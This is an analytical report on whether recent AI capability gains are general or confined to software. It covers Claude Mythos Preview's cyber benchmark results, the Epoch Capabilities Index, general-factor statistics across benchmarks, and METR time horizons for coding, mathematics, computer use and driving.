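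AISI also measures time horizons on shorter security tasks. In February 2026 it estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, close to the 4.2 months it calculates from METR's software tasks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the cyber trend predicted. AISI cannot say precisely how much better, because Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at the six tasks that take an expert more than eight hours.

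### Writing exploits and finding flaws

In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into a cyber ECI. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some earlier comparisons had found the two models about equal, partly because they used an older version of Mythos Preview.

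*How good is Mythos?* makes a case against a large jump, based on the CyberGym benchmark. A model is given 1,507 descriptions of old vulnerabilities and has to reproduce each one by making the program crash. Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, almost exactly on the trend line, and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. But Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated. About 5% of its descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw, and leading models cause a crash more than 95% of the time if any flaw in the program counts. The small gap between the two models is therefore weak evidence against a large jump.

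Harder tests show a large difference. ExploitGym, developed mainly by university researchers, gives a model two hours to exploit each of 898 vulnerabilities that developers have since patched. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, report that Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them in the intended way and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. ExploitBench uses 41 patched flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser and leaves standard protections switched on. Mythos Preview ran its own code through 21 of them. No other model did so in the standard harness, though one did so through two flaws with a proprietary harness.

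Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks, and ExploitBench's developers then verified the results. Much of the seven-month lead comes from these two benchmarks, along with AISI's networks and SCONE-Bench, Anthropic's own benchmark of attacks on programs that control cryptocurrency. The size of the lead therefore depends partly on results Anthropic produced itself.

The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is less clear. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for this skill, so it counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations reported. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above in May. The rise coincided with Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme to let partners use Mythos Preview to secure their software. When announcing the project, Anthropic wrote that the model had already found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities.

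Glasswing also sharply increased spending, with up to $100 million in free credits. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview a thousand times on OpenBSD for less than $20,000, or under $20 a run. At that price, $100 million would pay for more than five million runs. A model that finds a particular flaw in one run out of 500 has an 18% chance of finding it at least once in 100 runs and a 98% chance in 2,000 runs. The extra spending could therefore have produced a sharp rise in reported flaws even if Mythos Preview were no better at finding them than Opus 4.6.

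Two cases suggest that earlier models were already good at finding vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview found just one low-severity vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited code library that several AI tools had already searched, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than the earlier tools did, though curl may have had few serious flaws left to find. The start-up AISLE claims that even small, openly available models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic publicised. This is weaker evidence than the curl result, because recognising a flaw that someone has already described is easier than being the first to find it.

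The 7,000-entry-point test is some evidence to the contrary, since every model got the same number of runs. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at severity levels one and two, the lowest. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused 150 to 175 at level one and about 100 at level two. But Mythos Preview costs about five times as much per word as Opus 4.6, so an equal budget could buy several Opus runs at each entry point.

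Glasswing partners also praised the model. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered it as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. The partners received free access, so they are not neutral judges. Epoch AI concludes that the clearest improvements in discovery were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter most. Skill at writing exploits may explain part of this, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

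### Gains in other fields

If general improvements made Mythos Preview a better hacker, its scores should also have risen on tests unrelated to security. The system card compares the model with Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks, but differences in percentage points can mislead because a model that starts at 91% can gain at most nine points.

Odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, or p/(1 − p), are a fairer measure of gains at high scores than percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%, which gives odds of 0.808/0.192, or 4.21. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, which gives odds of 0.939/0.061, or 15.39, an increase by a factor of about 3.7. The same 13.1-point gain from a starting score of 50% would have raised the odds by a factor of only 1.7.

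Odds also fit the formula behind the ECI. The logarithm of a model's odds on a benchmark is s(C − D), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is the benchmark's slope. If capability rises from C₁ to C₂, the odds grow by a factor of e^(s(C₂ − C₁)), which depends on the slope but not the difficulty. An improvement that doubles the odds on one benchmark would quadruple them on another with twice the slope, so the factors below give only a rough comparison between fields.

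| Benchmark | What it tests | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Increase in odds over Opus 4.6 | Increase over the best earlier model listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2026 | Olympiad mathematics | 42.3% | 97.6% | 55× | 2.1× |
| GraphWalks | Following links through very long texts | 38.7% | 80.0% | 6.3× | 6.3× |
| CharXiv, no tools | Reading scientific charts | 61.5% | 86.1% | 3.9× | – |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Coding with images | 27.1% | 59.0% | 3.9× | – |
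| SWE-bench Verified | Coding | 80.8% | 93.9% | 3.7× | 3.7× |
| SWE-bench Pro | Longer coding tasks | 53.4% | 77.8% | 3.1× | 2.6× |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line tasks | 65.4% | 82.0% | 2.4× | 1.5× |
| CyberGym | Reproducing known vulnerabilities | 67% | 83% | 2.4× | – |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Coding in nine languages | 77.8% | 87.3% | 2.0× | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 40.0% | 56.8% | 2.0× | 1.6× |
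| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 91.3% | 94.5% | 1.6× | 1.0× |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 72.7% | 79.6% | 1.5× | 1.3× |
| MMMLU | Academic knowledge in 14 languages | 91.1% | 92.7% | 1.2× | 0.9–1.0× |

The last column compares Mythos Preview with the highest score among Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A dash means Anthropic gave no score for another company's model. Most scores for other companies' models come from their developers, who sometimes used a different harness.

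Chart reading improved about as much as coding, and following links through long texts improved more, which is moderate evidence against the view that only software skills improved. But science and general knowledge improved much less, and the median increase was larger for the five programming tests (3.1) than for the seven tests that cover neither programming nor security (2.0).

The large increase in mathematics mostly shows Anthropic catching up. GPT-5.4 had already scored 95.2% on the same olympiad, and Mythos Preview's odds of success were only about twice as high. The olympiad also has only six problems. Most of the other benchmarks have answers that a program can check, so the table does little to show whether progress is general or limited to tasks with checkable answers.

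Anthropic found signs that its models had memorised parts of SWE-bench, but removing the suspect problems shrank Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 percentage points. Anthropic also found most of the CharXiv questions and answers in the training text. Mythos Preview did slightly better on rewritten questions than on the originals, so memorisation probably explains little of its gain on CharXiv.

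The CyberGym increase is in the middle of the table. Anthropic later raised its estimate of Opus 4.6's score to 74%, which lowers the factor from 2.4 to 1.7. On this benchmark, hacking improved no more than coding did.

The results on ExploitGym are very different. Opus 4.6 exploited 15 of the 898 vulnerabilities (1.7%) and Mythos Preview exploited 157 (17.5%), so the odds of success rose by a factor of 12.5. But an exploit works only if many steps succeed. Suppose it takes ten steps, each with the same independent chance of success. Opus 4.6's chance per step would be about 66% (the tenth root of 1.7%), and Mythos Preview's would be 84%. The odds per step would rise from 1.98 to 5.25, a factor of 2.7. With five steps the factor would be 3.0, and with twenty it would be 2.5.

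Those factors are close to the increases on the coding tests. Real steps are neither independent nor equally hard, but the calculation shows that the same moderate improvement could have produced the leap in exploit writing. A separate cause, such as special training in security, is possible but not needed to explain the leap.

### Above the trend or on it

Anthropic's own figures suggest that its models' general capabilities had begun to improve faster. The company keeps its own version of the ECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It fitted one straight line to its older models' scores and another to its recent models' scores. The second line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the first, depending on where Anthropic divided the two periods. Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, so its score was very uncertain.

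The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the claims made for language models, cited Naam in objecting that Mythos Preview was "not actually off trend" on the public ECI, which he called a broader measure. Epoch AI had not yet released an official score, as Todd pointed out, so the claim relied on outsiders' estimates.

Both could be right, because Anthropic's trend includes only its own models, while the public trend follows the best model from any company. According to Epoch AI, the best public score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Suppose Anthropic had been improving at that rate but was four points behind the leader, and then caught up over four months. It would have gained 8.7 points, a rate of 26 points a year. That is 1.9 times its old rate, near the bottom of Anthropic's range, even though the best score in the industry rose no faster than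 before. The olympiad results show that Anthropic was behind in at least one field.

The public ECI is also too imprecise to detect a small lead. At 14 points a year, a three-month lead is 3.5 points, while the 90% interval for a single model can be nearly five points wide. A seven-month lead would be about eight points and should be noticeable. If Marcus is right, hacking probably moved further ahead of its trend than general ability did. That would be evidence against the general reading, on which one underlying ability should raise both, but only mild evidence, because the interval for the cyber lead begins at three months.

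Anthropic says the gains it could identify came from advances by its human researchers. It has not published the details, so outsiders cannot tell whether those advances were specific to coding.

### Other explanations

Mythos Preview may simply be a larger model than Opus 4.6. It cost $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens, about five times as much as Opus 4.6. That suggests a larger model, although the price could also reflect scarce computing power or the company's choice of margin. Larger models are usually better at many kinds of task. If size explains most of the gain, it improved both coding and hacking, and practice in coding may have contributed little to the hacking. That would support the view that progress is general, but it would make premise 4 of Anthropic's argument false.

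Greater use of computing power during the tests is a weaker explanation. AISI gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview the same budget of 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, and ExploitGym gave both two hours. But a larger model does more computation per token, so equal budgets do not mean equal computing. AISI also found that recent models benefit the most from higher token limits, and that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens.

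Tools such as code interpreters and better harnesses do not explain the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Marcus attributes much of AI's recent progress to them rather than to larger models, which may be true of the longer trend. But the two models used the same harness on ExploitBench, and on two other benchmarks Mythos Preview's gains over Opus 4.6 were larger without tools than with them. The odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 2.0 without tools and 1.6 with them on Humanity's Last Exam, and by 3.9 without tools and 3.7 with them on CharXiv.

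It remains a serious possibility that Anthropic trained Claude Mythos Preview on security tasks, as the separate-training reading would predict. Such tasks are easy to produce because software can automatically confirm many flaws. Carlini and colleagues chose to report mainly on flaws in how programs handle memory, partly because these are easy to verify. Heavy training on security tasks might have raised CyberGym scores faster than coding scores, which did not happen, but this is weak evidence because CyberGym is saturated. Outsiders cannot settle the question without access to the training tasks.

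Exploit writing is close to programming, which makes transfer plausible but also less significant. An agent writes exploits in the same loop it uses to fix bugs. Carlini and colleagues call exploit writing "a mostly mechanical process" that combines well-known techniques. A model could get much better at it by getting better at programming, without improving at diagnosing illness or judging a business plan. The gain in hacking therefore fits the software-only reading as well as broader ones. It also moderately supports the checkable-task reading, because the clearest improvement was in exploit writing, where the model can test immediately whether its attempt has worked.

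## Why benchmark scores rise together

Claude Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.6 at mathematics, science and reading charts as well as at coding. This is typical, as a model that beats another on one benchmark tends to beat it on most others. Epoch AI relies on this pattern in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single number that predicts most benchmark scores well. The pattern supports the general reading, on which one underlying ability improves everything, but less strongly than it first appears, because developers could also produce it by funding work on each skill separately.

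### How the ECI turns many scores into one number

The ECI formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))), comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. A model should score 50% when its capability, C, equals the benchmark's difficulty, D, and the slope, s, determines how quickly scores change around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles on coloured grids. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ.

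| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 (GPT-5) | 59% | 72% |
| 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 80% | 97% |

The last row applies the formula to Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026. These are predictions, and a model's real scores can differ.

The formula also works in reverse. A score p implies a capability of D + ln(p/(1 − p))/s. A score of 72% on ARC-AGI implies a capability of about 150, and so does a score of 59% on WeirdML. Suppose a model scores 72% on ARC-AGI but only 39% on WeirdML, which implies capabilities of 150 and 140. With least squares, the fitting method in Epoch AI's original paper, the best single number is about 148. A capability of 148 corresponds to scores of 65% and 56%, which differ from the actual scores by 7 and 17 points. Statisticians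 call these differences residuals. A single number describes models well if the residuals are small, and large residuals can be a sign of specialised skills.

Benchmark difficulties are also estimated from the scores. If the same models score lower on one benchmark than on another, the first is probably harder, and the capability estimate for a model that took only the harder one accounts for that. Many sets of values fit the scores equally well, so Epoch AI has to fix two models' values to set the scale. For example, adding five to every capability and difficulty does not change the predicted scores, and neither does doubling them all and halving every slope. The calculation does not use release dates, developers or computing power, so it does not assume that models improve over time.

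The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI found that the single number explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. The researchers knew that no single number could capture everything a model can do, but chose one as the simplest approach to try.

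Some of the residuals had a clear pattern. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. The researchers took this as weak evidence that the two companies had favoured different skills.

### Agreement between benchmarks

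A rank correlation measures how similarly two benchmarks rank models, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Epoch AI calculated it for every pair among 17 benchmarks (15 in its description of the data) and found a median of 0.73. When it sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If coding were a largely separate ability, coding benchmarks should correlate much more strongly with each other than with mathematics benchmarks.

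These correlations have two weaknesses. First, some pairs of benchmarks may share as few as five models. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would show a rank correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time, although the median of many pairs is more reliable than any one of them. Second, the models span a wide range of release dates. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and, as Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task. The newer model does better on nearly all of them, which raises the correlations even if models released at the same time have quite different strengths.

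Epoch AI also used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of what remains. The first sum, called the first component, captured about half of the variation. All its weights were positive, and the ones Epoch AI lists are fairly similar, from 0.30 for graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) to 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A model that scores high on this component generally does well across the benchmarks.

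The second component had positive weights for agentic tasks, such as using a computer (0.35 for OSWorld) and doing office work in a simulated company (0.42). It had negative weights for understanding video (−0.35) and for the hardest mathematics (−0.26). The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models, from two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest were all from OpenAI and included both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. The component therefore separates models more by developer than by strength.

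The author named this component "Claudiness" and leans slightly towards separate training because of it. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and without a similar investment in mathematics, its models were not exceptional in that subject. But the component was only slightly larger than expected from random data. The author also filled in missing scores by averaging the results of the five most similar models. This may have made the first component look larger than it is, because the method assumes that models with similar results on some benchmarks have similar results on the others.

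### Separate indices for software and mathematics

For its domain-specific ECIs, Epoch AI keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates only the models' capabilities. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) reported that Claude models usually had a higher software index than general index and a lower mathematics index. The software advantage had lasted through most generations. The mathematics gap seemed to be narrowing, and for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 it was less than a point, which is under four weeks of progress at the general index's usual 14 points a year.

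Both the general and the separate-training readings can explain the narrower gap. Better coding may have improved Claude's mathematics, or Anthropic may have started spending more on mathematics. The lasting lead in software fits separate training only slightly better, because the general reading also allows for some differences between models.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns that its method makes all the indices rise at the same overall pace, so the matching rise of the software and mathematics indices does not show that the two skills improve equally fast. For example, as the general ECI of the best models rises from 140 to 150, their typical score might rise from 27% to 73% on coding benchmarks and from 38% to 62% on mathematics benchmarks. The two indices would still rise at the same pace, even though the logarithm of the odds rises by 2 for coding (from −1 to 1) and by only 1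 for mathematics (from −0.5 to 0.5).

The general fit attributes both gains to the same ten-point rise in capability, so the coding benchmarks get a slope of 2/10, or 0.2, and the mathematics benchmarks get a slope of 1/10, or 0.1. The domain-specific calculation then divides each gain by its slope. The software index rises by 2/0.2 and the mathematics index by 1/0.1, both of which equal ten points. The indices therefore can't show whether models improved faster in one domain than the other. The raw scores can't show this either. Coding scores might rise faster because models improve faster at coding, or because the coding questions are all about equally hard, so that models go from failing most of them to solving most of them within a short time.

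The indices can still show a sudden jump in one field, as the cyber index did for Mythos Preview, or one company's models moving ahead of or behind the rest. If the gains of late 2025 had been limited to software, newer Claude models should have pulled further ahead on the software index and fallen further behind in mathematics. Instead, the gap in mathematics shrank, which is mild evidence that the gains were not limited to software.

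### How separate training can look like general ability

The correlations prove little, because coding and mathematics scores can rise together even when progress in one does not transfer to the other. In an invented example, three developers each train one model a year. Each unit of money spent on coding adds one point to the model's coding score and nothing to its mathematics score, and vice versa, so there is no transfer. Each developer has 40 units to spend across the two in the first year, 80 in the second and 120 in the third. Developer A prefers coding, B has no preference and C prefers mathematics. The table gives each model's coding score followed by its mathematics score.

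| Year | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25, 15 | 20, 20 | 15, 25 |
| 2 | 45, 35 | 40, 40 | 35, 45 |
| 3 | 65, 55 | 60, 60 | 55, 65 |

For any one developer, coding and mathematics scores have a correlation of 1 over the three years. Within any one year the correlation is −1, because developers who spend more on coding have less left for mathematics. Across all nine models it is 0.88, because budgets grow much more than developers' preferences between the two subjects differ. A principal component analysis of the nine models would give a first component that has equal positive weights and explains 94% of the variation. This component reflects the size of the budget, although it could be mistaken for general ability.

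With transfer, each unit spent on one skill also adds half a point to the other. In the first year, A's model scores 25 + 7.5 = 32.5 in coding and 15 + 12.5 = 27.5 in mathematics. C's model has the same two scores in reverse. The correlation within each year is still −1, and the correlation across all nine models rises to 0.99. So a negative correlation between models of the same date does not rule out transfer. Nobody could work out the amount of transfer from the scores either, because A's model would have had the same scores without any transfer if A had spent 32.5 units on coding and 27.5 on mathematics.

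A positive correlation within one year doesn't prove transfer either. If three developers had budgets of 60, 40 and 20 and each split its money equally between two fields, the richest would have the best model in both, even without transfer. In practice, a developer can have more money, more computing power, better data or better researchers than its rivals, and any of these could improve many skills at once.

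### General factors in people and in language models

Psychologists have debated a similar question for more than a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single general intelligence, g, to explain it. The first component of a set of such tests usually accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that the correlations could also arise without a single cause, if people have many small abilities and different tests draw on overlapping sets of them. For language models, these abilities might include keeping track of a long problem statement or doing arithmetic accurately. Training on code could strengthen them and so improve mathematics too, without raising anything like a general intelligence. The gains would transfer only to tasks that use the strengthened abilities.

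Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied the psychologists' methods to language models released between 2019 and 2025. For the 19 models with scores on all five common benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation. To see how much of this came from newer models being better, Krakauer subtracted the part of each score that the model's release date predicted. The first component then accounted for 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive, averaging 0.71.

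In the invented example, removing the effect of time would leave a correlation of −1. But among real models from around the same time, some are evidently better than others at nearly everything. A single underlying ability would explain this, but so would differences in size and budget.

Krakauer also looked for specialisation beneath the general factor by removing the first component. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks then became negative, and the average correlation was −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as a sign of separate groups of skills that the general factor had hidden, but removing the component makes a negative average almost automatic. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in that component, so each model's leftover scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model above its general level on some benchmarks has to be below it on others. If the leftover scores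 also vary by similar amounts, their average correlation must be about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25.

Scores on competition mathematics remained positively correlated with scores on graduate-level science (0.59), and scores on simple arithmetic problems remained positively correlated with scores on writing short programs (0.53). Any specialisation therefore did not divide neatly between code and everything else.

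The paper's title refers to a weakening of the general factor. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. Krakauer accepts that the later group, with four models, is too small for a statistical test. Saturation could produce the same result, because when scores approach the maximum, the small differences that remain are mostly chance, and chance differences on one benchmark don't predict those on another.

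Larger samples also show a strong general factor. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive like capabilities in large language models*, found one across 591 models and 12 tests. According to Krakauer, they preferred the term "general achievement" to "intelligence" because the tests mainly reflected acquired knowledge. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variation. However, a 2023 analysis cited in the *ADELE technical blog* found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling). The blog suggests that existing tests may not cover enough of what models can do.

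Haznitrama and colleagues then gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. The models' average scores across the three tests correlated strongly (0.86) with their average scores on standard benchmarks. The exception was Raven's matrices, a test in which a person chooses the pattern missing from a grid. When the models saw these puzzles as images, their scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with their general average.

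This might be a real ability that the standard benchmarks miss. But with ten models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, so a fairly strong correlation is still possible. The researchers also switched off extended reasoning for two models on this test, which may have changed the models' ranking. The difficulty may also lie in seeing the picture rather than in reasoning about it. In another of the three tests, a search for hidden tokens, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a written description to the picture.

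### What the general factor might be measuring

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis at Oxford, examines whether such factors measure abilities at all. A test has construct validity if it measures what its users think it measures. Kearns analysed openly available models' scores on 19 reasoning and language tasks. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that the model's size predicted. In a standard factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation, and models that scored highly on it tended to be large.

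Kearns suspects that the dominant factor mostly reflects model size, which would be a problem for anyone using it to measure reasoning. Like Mythos Preview's possibly larger size, this would be consistent with general progress but would not be evidence of transfer from code. The remaining correlation of 0.48 shows that size was not the whole explanation.

Kearns proposes a better model, which accounts for size and relates ability to scores by an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. In this model, the dominant factor splits into two, with 41% and 36% of the shared variation. The curve caused the split, since a version with the curve but without size gave nearly the same result, 41% and 37%. Part of the apparent unity of the scores therefore came from treating every percentage point as worth the same. The ECI already uses an S-shaped curve, but Epoch AI sets the number of abilities at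 one, so a second ability can only show up in the residuals.

An extension of the ECI from late August 2026 has four abilities instead of one, and includes groups of people alongside the models. The four abilities correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long agentic tasks and older question-and-answer tests. Most people find abstract picture puzzles easy and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single order of difficulty fits both. The leading models were ahead of every human group on scientific knowledge, including committees of experts. On abstract puzzles, they had probably overtaken the average person but not the experts.

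The four-ability version predicted held-out scores much better than a single number did. However, only 6% of the possible scores were available, and without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of abilities. One of the assumptions that solved this was that each new release in a model family is probably better than the last. That is reasonable for estimating missing scores, but it partly assumes that abilities rise together, so the results can't be used to test whether they do. Even with all the assumptions, four of the ten runs put the human groups in different positions.

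### Evidence that would separate the readings

These statistics do little to distinguish the general reading from separate training. Both readings predict the positive correlations, and Claude's uneven profile only slightly supports separate training. The choice of benchmarks makes the two even harder to tell apart. According to its *FAQ*, Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. Developers have good reason to train for valuable and widely used tests, so scores on them would rise together even if no skill carried over from one to another. The statistics also do little to test the checkable-task reading, because a program can score most of these benchmarks too.

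Epoch AI suggests checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark, which no model has trained on, follow the general component. They should if progress is general, but not if the gains come from separate training. As with Willison's pelican, outsiders can't be sure that no model has trained on the test. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when leading models do badly on them, which would make failures to generalise look more common than they are.

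A test written after the models had finished training would avoid some of this uncertainty. Researchers could give it to models of similar size and release date and check whether those with the largest recent gains in coding also gained the most on the new test. But few leading models come out at about the same time. With ten models, a correlation has to exceed 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, so researchers could easily miss a moderate amount of transfer.

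The two-copy experiment that could test Anthropic's explanation of Mythos Preview's hacking would also give the clearest evidence here. The developer would give only one copy the extra coding practice, then test both on mathematics, medicine and business advice. In the invented example, 20 more units spent on coding would raise the mathematics score by ten points if half of each gain carried over, and would not change it if there were no transfer. If mathematics improved but business advice did not, the result would favour the checkable-task reading, while an improvement in all three subjects would favour the general one.

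## Rates of progress in coding, mathematics, computer use and driving

The domain-specific ECIs cannot show whether AI is improving faster in one field than in another, because Epoch AI's method makes them all rise at the same pace. Time horizons can, at least in principle, because an hour of human work is the same unit in every field. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, estimated horizons for nine benchmarks, several of them outside software. If progress is confined to software, software horizons should have been growing much faster than the others.

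### Horizons estimated from published scores

For its own tasks, METR knows which ones each model solved. For most other benchmarks, only a model's overall percentage is public. METR kept the curve that relates success to human working time and added an allowance for lucky guesses:

P(success) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + (t/h)^β).

As before, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. The new term, c, is the chance of guessing the right answer, which is 1/4 for a question with four options and zero for an open question.

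A single percentage can't determine both h and β, so METR assumed that β equals its average on METR's own software tasks. That average is 0.87 in the formula above, which means each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a factor of about 1.8. METR then searched for the h at which the predicted average score matches the real one.

Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of open questions that take people 1, 4, 16 and 64 minutes. The table shows the horizon each score would imply, first with METR's slope and then with a slope twice as steep.

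| Overall score | Horizon with METR's slope | Horizon with a slope twice as steep |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 min | 8 min |
| 70% | 32 min | 25 min |
| 91% | 256 min | about 100 min |

The choice of slope hardly affects the estimated horizon of a model that gets about half the questions right. For a model that gets 91% right, it changes the estimate by a factor of more than two, and both estimates are longer than any task in the benchmark. METR warns of large errors when a horizon is far from the benchmark's typical task length. Where scores for easy, medium and hard questions were available, METR also estimated the slope. When it tried the shortcut on its own software tasks, the results were usually within 25% of the full method's and always within a factor of two.

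The method makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. On tests of video understanding, video length barely affected the models' scores, so METR left these tests out of the main comparison. A longer video does not necessarily require more steps, and a person can skip to the relevant part.

METR used a different method for driving. It took the average distance that Tesla cars drove on Full Self-Driving software before the driver had to take over, and converted it to time using speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If failures occur at a constant rate, once every k minutes on average, the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). That chance falls to one half at t = k × ln 2, or about 0.69k, so a car that averages 100 minutes between failures has a horizon of 69 minutes.

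### The pace in each field

Software, mathematics contests and graduate-level science questions had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. METR's own software tasks were in the middle of this group. Horizons for using a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about once every 20 months. METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential.

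Mathematics was improving at least as fast as coding, which is evidence against the view that progress was limited to software. On one set of contest problems, the time horizon doubled about every three months. Agents could have used code to do the calculations, but METR excluded agents that used code or other tools from its results on another mathematics benchmark, MATH.

The driving results are weaker evidence about the four readings, because Tesla's software is a separate system that better language models would not be expected to improve. They do show that AI systems don't all improve at the same pace. They may also be a misleading measure of self-driving, because owners may switch the software on only where they expect it to work well, and METR thinks that Waymo, a rival company, is probably far ahead.

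METR's choice of benchmarks may favour domains where progress is fast. Benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on. Researchers may also tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks mostly do not test. One of METR's researchers wrote in a later essay that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

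The human times are also rough. For MATH, the study's author timed himself on 28 questions. For competitive programming problems, he used his own times from practising for job interviews, about 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems. If all the times for a benchmark are too short by the same factor, the horizons are too short by that factor but the doubling time is still right. An error in the spread of times, however, makes the doubling time wrong. If the hard tasks take people much longer than assumed, the same rise in score represents more doublings.

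### Computer use: a prediction and a check

A 50-fold difference in horizons equals a delay of log₂ 50, or about 5.6, doublings. At four months per doubling, that is 22.6 months. A 40-fold difference would mean 21 months, and a 100-fold difference would mean 27. If each doubling took six months, a 50-fold difference would mean almost three years.

In March 2025, the starting point for METR's comparison, the best horizons in software were around 100 minutes, which implies about two minutes for computer use. If the computer-use horizon kept doubling every four months, it would reach about 27 minutes by June 2026 and 100 minutes by early 2027. METR's comparison included hardly any fields with short horizons, so METR did not know whether fields like computer use catch up, keep pace or stall.

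OSWorld, one of METR's two computer-use benchmarks, consists of short desktop tasks. According to Epoch AI, people take a median of about 112 seconds and succeed on some 73% of them. METR divides the human time by the success rate to allow for failed attempts, which gives about 2.6 minutes for a typical task. If every task were that long, a model that scores p would have a horizon of

h = 2.6 × (p/(1 − p))^(1/0.87) minutes.

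Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces official results for a corrected version of the benchmark. The table shows the formula's results for Anthropic models that worked only through the screen, with no separate channel for running code, and were limited to 100 steps. The values in the last column start at two minutes in March 2025 and double every four months.

| Model | Released | Score | Estimated horizon | Predicted horizon |
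|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 35.6% | 1.3 min | 1.7 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 41.4% | 1.7 min | 2.8 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 62.9% | 4.7 min | 5.7 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 72.1% | 7.7 min | 13 min |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 86.0% | 21 min | 27 min |

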